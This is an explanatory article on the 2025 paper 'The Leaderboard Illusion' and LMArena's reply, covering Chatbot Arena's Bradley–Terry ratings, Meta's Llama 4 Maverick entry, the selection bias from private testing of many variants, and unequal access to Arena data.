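# "The Leaderboard Illusion": the 2025 critique of Chatbot Arena's rankings and the Arena's response

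## How Chatbot Arena ranks models, and how the dispute began

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, is a 2025 research paper about Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI chatbots by visitors' votes. The researchers, from the AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes, argued that the ranking favoured a handful of large companies. They said these companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score, and also collected far more of the site's data than anyone else. The site's operators disputed several of the numbers and denied favouritism, but changed some of their rules.

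Researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego started Chatbot Arena in April 2023. It later became LMArena, a name its operators also used for themselves during the dispute. As of 2026 it is called Arena and, by its own count, has leaderboards in ten arenas, covering hundreds of models.

### Battles and the Arena score

The leaderboard is based entirely on battles, in which a visitor types any prompt and two models, labeled "Model A" and "Model B", answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for one answer or the other, calls it a tie, or rejects both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study that uses Arena votes, counts this anonymity as a strength because nobody can reward a model for its reputation. The site, not the visitor, chooses which two models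 appear.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained in *Chatbot Arena*, the founding paper, that they asked people to compare answers rather than mark them out of ten because it is hard to hold so many strangers to one marking scheme. They also deliberately let voters write their own questions. A conventional test has a fixed list of questions, which can leak into the text on which companies train their models. New questions from the public are harder to prepare for. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

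A pile of votes on pairs is not yet a ranking, and raw win rates would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves for sports and video games. It turns wins and losses between pairs into one strength number per competitor. If Ri and Rj are the ratings of models i and j, then:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

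These ratings are the Arena scores. For a model with a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so the model's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. A lead of 10 points gives only 51.4%, but it can still decide which of two models ranks higher.

A program calculates ratings for all the models together, finding the set that would make the recorded results of all the battles most probable. The site originally used Elo, the chess system, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game. Chiang and colleagues replaced it with Bradley–Terry scores, which are better for statistical estimation, but companies went on announcing their "ELO". Each score has a margin of error. In the founding paper's method, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose margins lie entirely above its own, so models with similar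 scores can share a rank.

The rankings depend on some assumptions, and the critics built their case on three of them. The first is unbiased sampling, which means that the battles behind a published score have to be a fair sample of the model's performance. If a company enters ten identical copies of one model, their scores will differ slightly by chance, and the highest score will overstate what the model can do, even if every vote was honest.

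The formula also requires constant conditions, because it compares models that have never met through the opponents they share. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time. That inference fails if the contest has changed between battles. "The Leaderboard Illusion" gives the example of Tom, who beats Susan at chess, while Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis. From these results we can infer something about how Tom would do against Ronald at chess, but nothing about tennis. The mix of prompts on the Arena does change over time. By the paper's count, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

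Finally, the comparisons have to form a connected network, in which a chain of battles links every model to every other. However the models are divided into two groups, each group must also have at least one win against the other. If the field splits into two groups that never meet, the votes can't show how one group's scores compare with the other's.

Chiang and colleagues knew that real voters would not follow the formula exactly, so they chose margins of error that remain valid when it fits imperfectly. These margins do not correct for somebody choosing which results to publish.

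### Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025

By 2025 a place near the top of the leaderboard was worth a lot. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were now judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. Reiter (2025), an academic, also thought that a high position was worth money to vendors, above all from investors. The press and the public had little else to go by. Willison told The Verge, in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that the Arena was the most respected general benchmark "because all of the other ones suck".

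When Meta launched its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it put an Arena score near the top of the announcement. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) presented two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For the larger one, Maverick, it cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, so an open-weight model seemed to have caught up with the best closed ones.

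The "experimental chat version" on the leaderboard was a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had optimized "for conversationality", according to its fine print. The Maverick that people could download was a different model. The news site TechCrunch reported this first, and others soon noticed that the two behaved very differently. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that the Arena score had been the flagship result of the launch, and called Meta's failure to release the model behind it a major slight to the company's community.

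LMArena responded on 8 April (7 April in the United States). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that the company should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the downloadable version to its battles, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, and promised to update its policies. The tuning was easy to see in the published battles. The Decoder (2025) described the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

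A few days later, the released version of Maverick received its own score and ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch noted in *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* that it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The two Mavericks were different models and voters preferred the chattier one, so the fall of thirty places doesn't measure how much a company can gain through luck by testing many versions. The problem was that the score belonged to a model nobody outside Meta could use. Willison told The Verge that this made the score "completely worthless to me".

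Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules. A more serious rumour also circulated that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions of other benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president for generative AI, denied this, saying "we would never do that", and attributed the uneven quality users reported to implementations that were not yet stable.

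Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more forthcoming three weeks later in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel remarked that Maverick now ranked 35th, Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version "that could be way at the top", and that the released version had not been tuned this way. He called many of these benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and said that optimising too much for them had led Meta astray, because they often don't measure what people do with its products. He was admitting that Meta had built its leaderboard entry to please Arena voters, though his criticism of benchmarks could also be read as resentment of Maverick's low ranking.

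In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and, according to Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, then sidelined the company's entire generative AI organisation. LeCun was on poor terms with Meta's new AI leadership by then, which is a reason to treat his account with some caution. His remarks about swapping models agree with Meta's own fine print, except that they suggest it happened on more than one benchmark. They do not contradict Al-Dahle, since using a different model for each test is not the same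 as training on the answers.

### The paper, its authors and its data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* went online on 29 April 2025, the same day as the Zuckerberg interview. It reported that Maverick was part of wider private testing by Meta, which had entered 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4. A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that takes part in battles under a codename, and only the provider, the company or laboratory that submitted it, sees its score. LMArena acknowledged the practice, saying in a response quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* that it had helped Meta with pre-release testing "like we have helped many other model providers".

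The paper has 13 authors. Several work at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and the others are at institutions including Princeton, Stanford, MIT, the universities of Waterloo and Washington, and the Allen Institute for AI. The study grew out of a complaint about Aya Expanse, an open-weight model that Cohere had entered in the autumn of 2024. Cohere's researchers thought it was appearing in fewer battles than closed models were, and in November they asked the organisers about this. During those talks they learned that some providers were testing several variants in private. In December the organisers published a policy committing them to a consistent sampling rate, the share of a day's battles in which a given model appears. The authors believe their questions partly prompted the policy. They continued to see uneven rates and codenamed models, and decided to investigate properly.

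The paper includes all of this, along with a list of the models Cohere has entered on the leaderboard since March 2024. Cohere competes with the companies it accuses of having an unfair advantage, and it gains if the rules change. But a competitor is also better placed than an outsider to do this kind of study, because Cohere had its own record of the prompts the Arena sent to its models, nearly 200,000 single-turn conversations, and could enter private variants itself to see what happened.

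"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The authors combined Cohere's records with data LMArena had published, the leaderboard's history, and a sample of battles they scraped from the site between January and March 2025. The findings on private testing rest mainly on the scraped sample, because LMArena removes private battles from the data it releases. The sample is also the weakest part of the evidence in one respect, because it covers only the three months before Llama 4. The authors acknowledge that Meta came out highest for private testing in a period that coincided with its own launch, and that they may have undercounted companies with fewer launches at the time. They leave vote rigging, the use of dishonest votes to push a model up or down, to other researchers.

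A revised version followed on 12 May 2025, and later that year the paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in machine learning. By then the abstract no longer named the companies, though its figures were unchanged. The earlier abstract named Meta as the company with 27 private variants, while the conference abstract says "one provider" tested 27 "before making one model public at the second position". It also refers to Google and OpenAI as "the top two providers".

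### What each side holds

Singh and colleagues argue that a leaderboard stops being a scientific measurement once competitors can choose which of their scores the public sees, because readers cannot tell whether a top score reflects a better model or only more attempts. They consider this the most urgent problem to fix. They also object that only a few providers seemed to know about private testing, and that closed models appeared in more battles and stayed on the site longer, which gave their makers more data to learn from. They call the conduct of some top labs "a new low for the AI research field", but they do not want the Arena to shut down. They praise the small team that built it, think many of the problems arose gradually as the ranking became more important than anyone had planned, and believe that large-scale voting by real users is a valuable signal when it is done right.

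In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argues that early testing helps providers identify their best models, that the feedback benefits both providers and the wider community, and that "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". It says that any provider may submit as many variants as the system has room for, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. It also points to its policy on unreleased models, public since March 2024, under which it publishes scores only for models that the public can use. LMArena accepts that luck plays a part in a winning score, but says that the effect fades quickly because new voters keep judging the chosen model after its release, so any lasting boost has to come from a model that people really do prefer.

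## Does private testing inflate a model's score?

The amount luck can add to a published score depends partly on how many variants the company tested. The Arena did not list private variants, so the critics had to count them from outside.

### Counting the codenames

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the researchers wrote a script that took part in about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025. It asked both models who they were, then asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. The Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes should not have changed any model's score. The script saved the models' names and answers. It collected 5,864 battles, plus about 500 from the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models, which can read images.

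The researchers attributed a codenamed model to a company when its answers consistently named that company. On the main leaderboard, they found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Including the vision leaderboard, Meta had 43. Cohere had four, or six with vision. The researchers had entered the four as part of their own experiments, and they say Cohere had never tested privately before. OpenAI had three in all, xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun had one each, and academic labs had none.

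Chatbots' answers about who built them are unreliable. Several of the codenamed models identified themselves as ChatGPT but belonged to LMArena, which was testing a system that routes prompts to other companies' models. The researchers knew about that project and corrected for it. Two of Nvidia's private models answered that Nvidia had built them on Meta's Llama. If a similar model had mentioned only Llama, the researchers would have counted it as Meta's. Fourteen codenamed models never gave a usable answer.

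Meta's high count is fairly secure despite these doubts. The evidence is weakest for the seven models codenamed "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", none of which gave more than four identifying answers. Each of the other 20 gave at least eight, and one gave 73. Even without those seven, Meta had twice as many models as Google.

The count for Google is more doubtful. The paper links the ten variants to the release of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model. Armand Joulin, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Google had sent the Arena only one Gemma 3 model before release. The paper's appendix is consistent with his objection, since the name Gemma appeared in the responses of only one of the ten models, codenamed "zizou-10". The responses of the other nine showed only that Google had trained them. Google may well have tested ten models, most of them versions of something else. A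 company gets ten chances at one good score only if all ten variants are of the same model. Meta's 27 variants may also have been divided between the two Llama 4 models it launched.

The evidence for the period before January 2025 is circumstantial. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI replaced it on 20 November, and Google regained first place with another model the next day. "The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that nobody could develop models that fast without testing several at once. That is plausible, but Google could also have had a second model nearly finished when it entered the first.

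### Why the best of many scores is too high

When a developer tests several variants of a model, the one with the highest score has probably had some luck with its prompts and voters. Publishing only that score is best-of-N selection, and the part of the score due to luck is selection bias.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" proves that the best of N variants has a higher expected score than a typical variant, unless the scores do not vary. Suppose F(x) is the chance that one variant scores x or less. The best variant scores x or less only if all N do, and for independent variants the chance of that is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1. For example, if one variant has a 50% chance of scoring 1200 or less, two variants will both do so 25% of the time, and ten will all do so about 0.1% of the time.

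This establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. To illustrate the size, the researchers ran a simulation. For each number of variants from 1 to 50, they drew that many scores at random from a bell curve centred on 1200 and kept the highest, repeating this 100 times. In a second simulation, a company with slightly weaker models overtook a stronger rival by testing several and publishing the best, while the rival entered only one.

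LMArena correctly objected in its reply that the gain in such a simulation depends on the width of the bell curve, which the researchers chose themselves.

The published figures are also inconsistent. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the chart, describes the claim as a gain of 100 points from testing 20 variants. The main text of the revised paper of May 2025 gives about 100 points for ten variants, but an appendix gives 50 points for 20. The paper's two figures can't both describe the same curve, because testing more variants never lowers the expected maximum. In a normal distribution, the highest of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 20 is 1.87 above. The main text therefore implies that variants differ by a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the appendix implies about 27.

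In their NeurIPS slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues kept the simulation of the two companies but left out both the 50-point and 100-point figures. The 50-point figure is better because it is explained more fully, but it only shows what would happen if variants differed by that much. The 100-point figure should be dropped.

### Two tests on the real Arena

The researchers also tried multiple submissions on the Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. They also compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been serious candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

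LMArena complained that it had given the researchers margins of error and the paper left them out. It put the scores of the identical copies at 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054, plus or minus about 20. If these are the usual 95% margins, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 17 points, and two identical models would score at least 15 points apart a little over a third of the time.

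LMArena treated this as a refutation. But the scores of identical copies can differ only by chance, and the researchers wanted to demonstrate the effect of chance. A company free to choose which score to publish would still have chosen the 1069.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" goes too far, though, in calling the result "a very conservative lower bound". By the paper's own formula, the standard error of an Arena score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. Margins of 27 points correspond to only about 600 votes. At 3,000 votes, the typical gap between two identical copies would be about 7 points, and choosing the luckier copy would gain only half that gap over the average of the two.

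The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B is harder to attribute to chance. If their margins of error were similar to the smaller model's, the gap would be about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40, so voters probably preferred one version to the other. However, the researchers describe the two scores as "the extreme ends" of what the models obtained. If that means they picked the widest gap, the evidence is weaker than the one-in-40 figure suggests.

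### How much of the gain is luck?

LMArena made its own estimate by simulating 50 identical variants. It used the Bradley–Terry model, which the critics' simulation had left out, and took the starting conditions from real Arena data. LMArena found that with 3,000 votes, the best variant scored about 11 points too high.

The critics' estimate of the effect of pure luck is within a few points of the Arena's. In an appendix, the revised *Leaderboard Illusion* calculates a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes. The approximation it uses runs high for small numbers of variants, and the exact expected maximum is about 14 points.

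The two sides disagree about variants that really are different. The researchers consider identical variants unrealistic, because a company's candidates differ in their training data, settings and random starting points. LMArena replies in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the researchers' simulation doesn't separate luck from the choice of a better model, and that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!"

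A worked example, which comes from neither side, separates the two effects. Suppose a company tests 27 identical variants, and each score has a standard error of 6 points, about what 3,000 votes would give. The highest of 27 draws lies on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 12 points too good. The company releases it, and 2,000 fresh votes come in. These votes carry no selection bias, but if the old 3,000 stay in the calculation, the bias shrinks only to:

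12 × 3,000 / 5,000 ≈ 7 points

Bringing it down to 1 point would take 33,000 fresh votes. Throwing out the old votes would remove it at once.

If the variants' true scores also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6²), or about 21, and the winner leads the average variant by about 42 points. Of that lead, 20² / (20² + 6²), or 92%, is real. That is about 38 points, and the other 3 or 4 are luck. Luck adds less than it does when the variants are identical because real differences now mostly decide which one wins.

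| 27 variants, standard error 6 points | Winner's lead over the average variant | Luck | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical variants | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| True scores vary by 20 points | 42 | 3–4 | 38 |

More new votes won't remove the 38 points, because voters actually prefer that variant. The researchers write that here "selection bias does not vanish", but what remains isn't bias in the ordinary statistical sense. The example also assumes a spread of 20 points, a value the paper uses for illustration. The researchers never saw the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so nobody outside the companies and the Arena can say how much those variants differed.

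### Old votes and small margins

LMArena argued that fresh votes cancel out the part of the inflation that comes from luck. That happens fastest if the Arena discards the votes from private testing, which it did not do. By its own account, LMArena had been announcing pre-tested models on the leaderboard once they had 2,000 votes, counted "since the beginning of testing". A model could therefore enter the leaderboard with its selection bias undiluted, just when its maker was most likely to be quoting the score.

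In its first public reply to the paper, LMArena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. This answer disappointed Willison because it did not address cherry-picking. The rule stops a company from advertising the score of a model it keeps private, but the company still sees all the scores before choosing which model to release.

Even the boosts LMArena called "minimal" can change a model's rank, because the models' scores are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the top model at the time beat the 20th-ranked one only 58% of the time, a difference of about 56 points, or 3 points per place. At that spacing, a leftover bias of 7 points would raise a model about two places, and the 11 points LMArena itself estimated would raise it three or four.

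Hays and colleagues at MIT also simulated how extra entries affect a ranking. They treated the Arena's scores of 1 January 2026 as the true scores, added between one and five exact copies of a model, and simulated the votes. Some models rose seven or more places with a single copy. The gains were largest in categories with few votes per pair of models, such as coding, and for models whose scores were close together. Each copy gives the model's maker another chance to get a high score by luck. Adding a competitor also shifts every model's results slightly, but Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small as votes accumulate.

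Their setting differs from private testing because every copy stays on the public leaderboard. Hays and colleagues side with LMArena on private testing, provided that votes from the testing don't count toward the public ranking. If the ranking uses only new votes, a company can't benefit from lucky private scores. The Arena did not meet that condition in early 2025.

They also propose a way to stop companies from benefiting by submitting identical copies of a model. Each company would rank its own models, and no model could score higher than one its maker had ranked above it. A company with two identical copies would have to rank one above the other without knowing which would score higher by chance, so the second copy would not help it.

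Researchers have found the same bias on conventional benchmarks, which don't use voters. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests a statistical correction by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, ranking the models on one half and checking their scores on the other. The second half serves the same purpose as fresh votes on the Arena. Across 200 such splits per benchmark, the correction removed most of the inflation in the winners' scores.

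### A better model, or one better suited to the Arena?

If luck adds only modestly to the best variant's score and can be removed, most of what a company could gain from testing many different variants is a real increase in appeal to Arena voters. LMArena considers that an improvement. Similarly, a restaurant that tries 27 recipes on its customers and keeps the favourite ends up with a dish they like more.

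The critics reply that companies usually finish development with several candidates of similar overall quality, each better at different things. A clear lead on the Arena can persuade a company to choose the candidate that suits Arena voters, possibly at the expense of other uses. Whether that counts as overfitting depends on whether the winner is also better elsewhere, which the Arena's votes don't measure. The downfall of Llama 4 Maverick, whose chatty leaderboard version Meta never released, at least shows that appeal to voters can be tuned separately. The Decoder also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a former Tesla and OpenAI engineer, who grew "a bit suspicious" of the Arena when a Gemini model led it by a wide margin but disappointed him in use. This is only one person's experience, though Karpathy is unusually well informed.

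Private testing can make the ranking misleading even if the entire gain is real. Suppose two companies' variants are equally good on average, but one company tests 27 and releases the winner while the other picks one without testing. Under the worked example's assumptions, the first company's model has a true lead of 38 points and wins about 55% of battles between the two. The ranking is useful to a user choosing between the models. But an investor who reads it as a measure of which company builds better models is misled, because the lead came from the testing.

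### Who could test?

It matters whether every company had the same chance to test models privately. "The Leaderboard Illusion" accused the Arena of an "unstated policy" of letting selected providers test many variants at once. LMArena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and was open to any provider.

The old policy supports part of each account. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the Arena, offered anonymous testing to "open-source and commercial model providers". It would add an unreleased model under a codename and keep it there until the rating settled or the provider withdrew it. LMSYS would then privately share the rating and up to 20% of the votes with the provider, and remove the model. So anyone who read the policy could learn that private scores existed and that companies could withdraw models. The policy also said that providers could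 test "their unreleased models", in the plural. But it described the procedure for one model at a time, set no limit on how many variants a provider could enter, and never mentioned that a provider could test several in parallel and release the one that scored highest. After the dispute, LMArena promised to "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which amounts to admitting that it had not done so before.

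LMArena also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for labs such as OpenAI or xAI. This is a good answer to the claim that only a favoured few could test privately. It also suggests that the scrape missed some models, since the researchers had found six from Cohere and only one from xAI. But Cohere already knew of the practice from the organisers, and entered at least some of its variants to study it. Its case shows that a company that knew to ask could get access, but it is unclear how many others knew. The comparison also leaves out Meta, which had 43 models.

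There is strong evidence that providers used private testing unequally, but little evidence that LMArena turned anyone away. The researchers inferred that only some providers knew about the option because providers used it unevenly and no academic labs were among them. But a small lab with one finished model would look the same in the data whether or not anyone had told it. LMArena offered private testing only "as long as we have capacity for it", and it did not explain how it divided that capacity when one company wanted to test dozens of models.

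## Do large companies get more from the Arena's data?

Each variant a company enters, private or public, also brings it data. The Arena usually sends visitors' prompts to the models through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. A company that runs its own API receives every prompt its models answer and can keep them all, though it doesn't see the votes that way.

Developers whose models ran on somebody else's servers could only use published data or ask the organisers, who would share up to 20% of the data on a developer's own models, including votes. LMSYS set the 20% limit to reduce the risk of overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a test instead of the skill it is meant to measure. But the limit did not cover prompts a company collected through its own API. The rules also did not forbid training on Arena data, and the same policy offered early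 access to providers "who wish to improve their models".

### Who gets the data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates the shares by counting the battles each public model had fought. OpenAI comes out at 20.4% of all data and Google at 19.2%. With Meta and Anthropic added, four companies had 62.8%, about 68 times as much as the leading academic and non-profit labs combined. The researchers also grouped the 243 models by licence:

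| Group | Models | Share of data | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Open-source | 41 | 8.8% | 0.21% |

The average proprietary model got about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source one. The gap in total shares, 61.4% for proprietary models and 8.8% for open-source ones, is much larger because there were nearly three times as many proprietary models as open-source ones.

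The paper's percentages understate how many prompts the largest companies saw, because they are shares of all appearances and each battle has two. With 20.4% of appearances, OpenAI could have received up to 40.8% of all prompts, if its models never met each other. The percentages also leave out private variants, which can add a lot. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

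LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the Arena, not 8.8%, and wrongly claimed that the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The 8.8% covers only models under fully open licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. The paper counts Llama and Gemma in a separate open-weight group, and the two groups add up to 38.5%. It treats models with no stated licence as proprietary, which might explain some of the remaining 2.4-point difference. LMArena does have a point about emphasis, since anyone who saw only the 8.8% would think open models barely featured.

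It is less clear what the 40.9% measures. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) gives "nearly 41%" as the proportion of battles "involving an open model", which would include battles where the other model was closed. If the Arena paired models at random, open models would need only 23% of the appearances to feature in 41% of battles. Read literally, LMArena's statistic would suggest a smaller open share than the critics' estimate. LMArena probably measured roughly the same thing as the critics and worded it loosely. On either reading, proprietary models got more than half the data.

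### Sampling rates

How fast a model collects data depends on its sampling rate, for which the paper's figures are rougher. For each company, the researchers took the highest rate that any of its models reached in a single day in their scraped sample, using only days with at least 100 battles. Google and OpenAI both reached 34%, xAI 22%, Meta 17.9%, and the start-up Reka 3.3%. Google's peak was 52 of 152 battles on 31 January 2025, for a private variant codenamed "enigma". OpenAI's was 34 of 100 on 28 February, for a version of GPT-4.5 dated the day before, and Reka's was 5 of 151.

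Comparing peaks like this has the same problem the critics found in private testing. Google had about 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances at an unusually high day. But luck can't explain the gap between 3% and 34%, since the margin of error on OpenAI's 34 battles in 100 is only about 9 points either way.

The peaks are misleading about ordinary models, though. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B peaked at 4.5%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 1.7%, lower than Reka's model.

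LMArena says it deliberately shows the best and newest models more often, whoever made them, because visitors come to try the best models and a new model needs votes quickly to get a reliable score. This fits much of the scraped data. DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, both recent models with downloadable weights, each reached about 13%. But OLMo 2 32B, an Allen Institute model whose version name dates it to March 2025, peaked at 3.3% that month, while Google's Gemma 3, also new, reached 10.6%. Either LMArena expected less of OLMo from the start, or it applied the policy unevenly.

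The Arena's founding paper had proposed a rule that picks whichever pair of models would most reduce the uncertainty in the scores. The critics saw no sign that the site was using this rule. Uneven sampling doesn't by itself bias Bradley–Terry scores, but it makes the scores of rarely shown models less precise and sends the most prompts to companies already near the top.

### Does training on Arena data help?

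The imbalance matters more if Arena data improves a model's results. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters in three separate runs, each with the same settings and about 166,000 training examples. In the three runs, 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena battles, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, maths and code.

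The three resulting models then answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a fixed set of hard questions taken from the Arena. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged their answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
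| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The "112%" in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in the win rate from the first run to the last:

(49.9 − 23.5) / 23.5 ≈ 1.12

The model went from losing about three times out of four to winning about half the time. That is a big improvement, but the 112% gain is so large in large part because the model started with a low win rate. A model that started at 50% could at most double its win rate, a gain of 100%.

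LMArena objected that the experiment doesn't support a claim about the Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a static set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. However, a test whose rankings match human votes on ordinary models can still misrank a model trained on exactly this kind of prompt. LMArena is right that the 112% is not a gain on the live site. The May version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* placed the gain "on the arena distribution", but the conference abstract is more careful and specifies ArenaHard.

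The MMLU scores hardly moved, and the researchers took this as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. MMLU can't settle that, because it tests multiple-choice answers and would probably miss an improvement in open-ended conversation. The model trained without Arena data may have lacked practice with the questions real people ask, in which case adding the data produced a better chatbot in general. A more convincing test would have people judge answers to open-ended prompts from outside the Arena.

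The complaint is also that some companies have more Arena data than others, whereas the experiment compares having none with having a lot. The first 30% of Arena data added 19 points, and the next 40% added only 7. The 30% run used only about 50,000 examples, and LMArena had released 1.5 million prompts to the public by April 2025, so a small lab could perhaps get much of the benefit without any API traffic of its own. The researchers call their estimate conservative because proprietary models may have trained on five to ten times as much data, but the shrinking gains are a reason not to extrapolate too far.

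### Last month's questions

API traffic is more recent than published data, an advantage that matters more if visitors keep asking the same things. Using Cohere's own record of Arena prompts, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. Counting near-identical prompts raised this to 9%. Prompts also repeated often within each month. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025.

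The Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. It reports that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day. The analysis used a much looser test of similarity than Cohere's, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Many of the repeats were greetings, or trick questions like how many r's there are in "strawberry". Others came from one person trying the same prompt on several pairs of models. The Arena removes duplicate greetings before it calculates the rankings, so a company gains little by improving its model's responses to them.

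An earlier check also suggests that repeated prompts don't matter much. According to LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), about 9% of the prompts in Llama 3's battles with other top models were duplicates, and removing them did not significantly change its win rate. Memorising old questions would help with only a minority of battles, while learning what kinds of answer Arena visitors like could help with nearly all of them, even without repeated prompts.

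The fine-tuning experiment makes it plausible that a company could specialise a model in this way. Nobody has shown that a particular provider did so with its Arena traffic, or that it gained nearly as much on the live site as the model did in the experiment. The critics call the practice likely because so much money depends on the ranking. Meta's tuning of the experimental Maverick makes that easier to believe, although it doesn't show which data Meta used.

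### How many models did the Arena retire?

A model collects Arena data only while it takes part in battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts 205 of the 243 public models as "silently deprecated", meaning that the Arena had cut their sampling rates to nearly zero without announcing it. The official list of retired models had only 47 names. The researchers counted a model as inactive if it averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025.

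The figure of 205 is too high to count only silent retirements. The paper reports that 66% of the silently retired models were open-weight or open-source, but 66% of 205 is 135, and there were only 124 such models in total.

The 205 seems to include the models on the official list. The paper's retirement rates, which count official and silent retirements together, are 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight and 89% for open-source. (Its appendix suggests that the two open figures are swapped, which makes no practical difference.) Applied to the 119, 83 and 41 models in these groups, the rates give a total of 205. If all 47 models on the official list are among the 205, about 158 retirements were silent, still more than three times the official number.

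About 20% of proprietary models were still active, compared with 12% of open ones. The researchers did not adjust for the models' age or quality. The Arena's policy allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its maker had released two newer ones in the same series, or if several providers offered better models at the same or a lower price. If open models were older or weaker on average, even a neutral rule would have removed more of them. The uneven notice is harder to excuse, since the official list of retired models included 30% of the proprietary models but only 2.4% of the open-weight ones.

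Some models may have gradually stopped appearing in battles without anyone deciding to retire them. The Arena gets a limited number of votes a day and gives extra battles to new models, including private variants, so private testing leaves fewer battles for older public models.

### Can retirement change the ranking?

A retired model's old votes stay in the calculation, and the critics used two simulations to show how this could go wrong. The first has 2,000 battles between four models, A, B, C and D, on two kinds of task. Most early battles use Task 1 and most later ones use Task 2. B beats D 90% of the time on Task 1 but only 20% of the time on Task 2.

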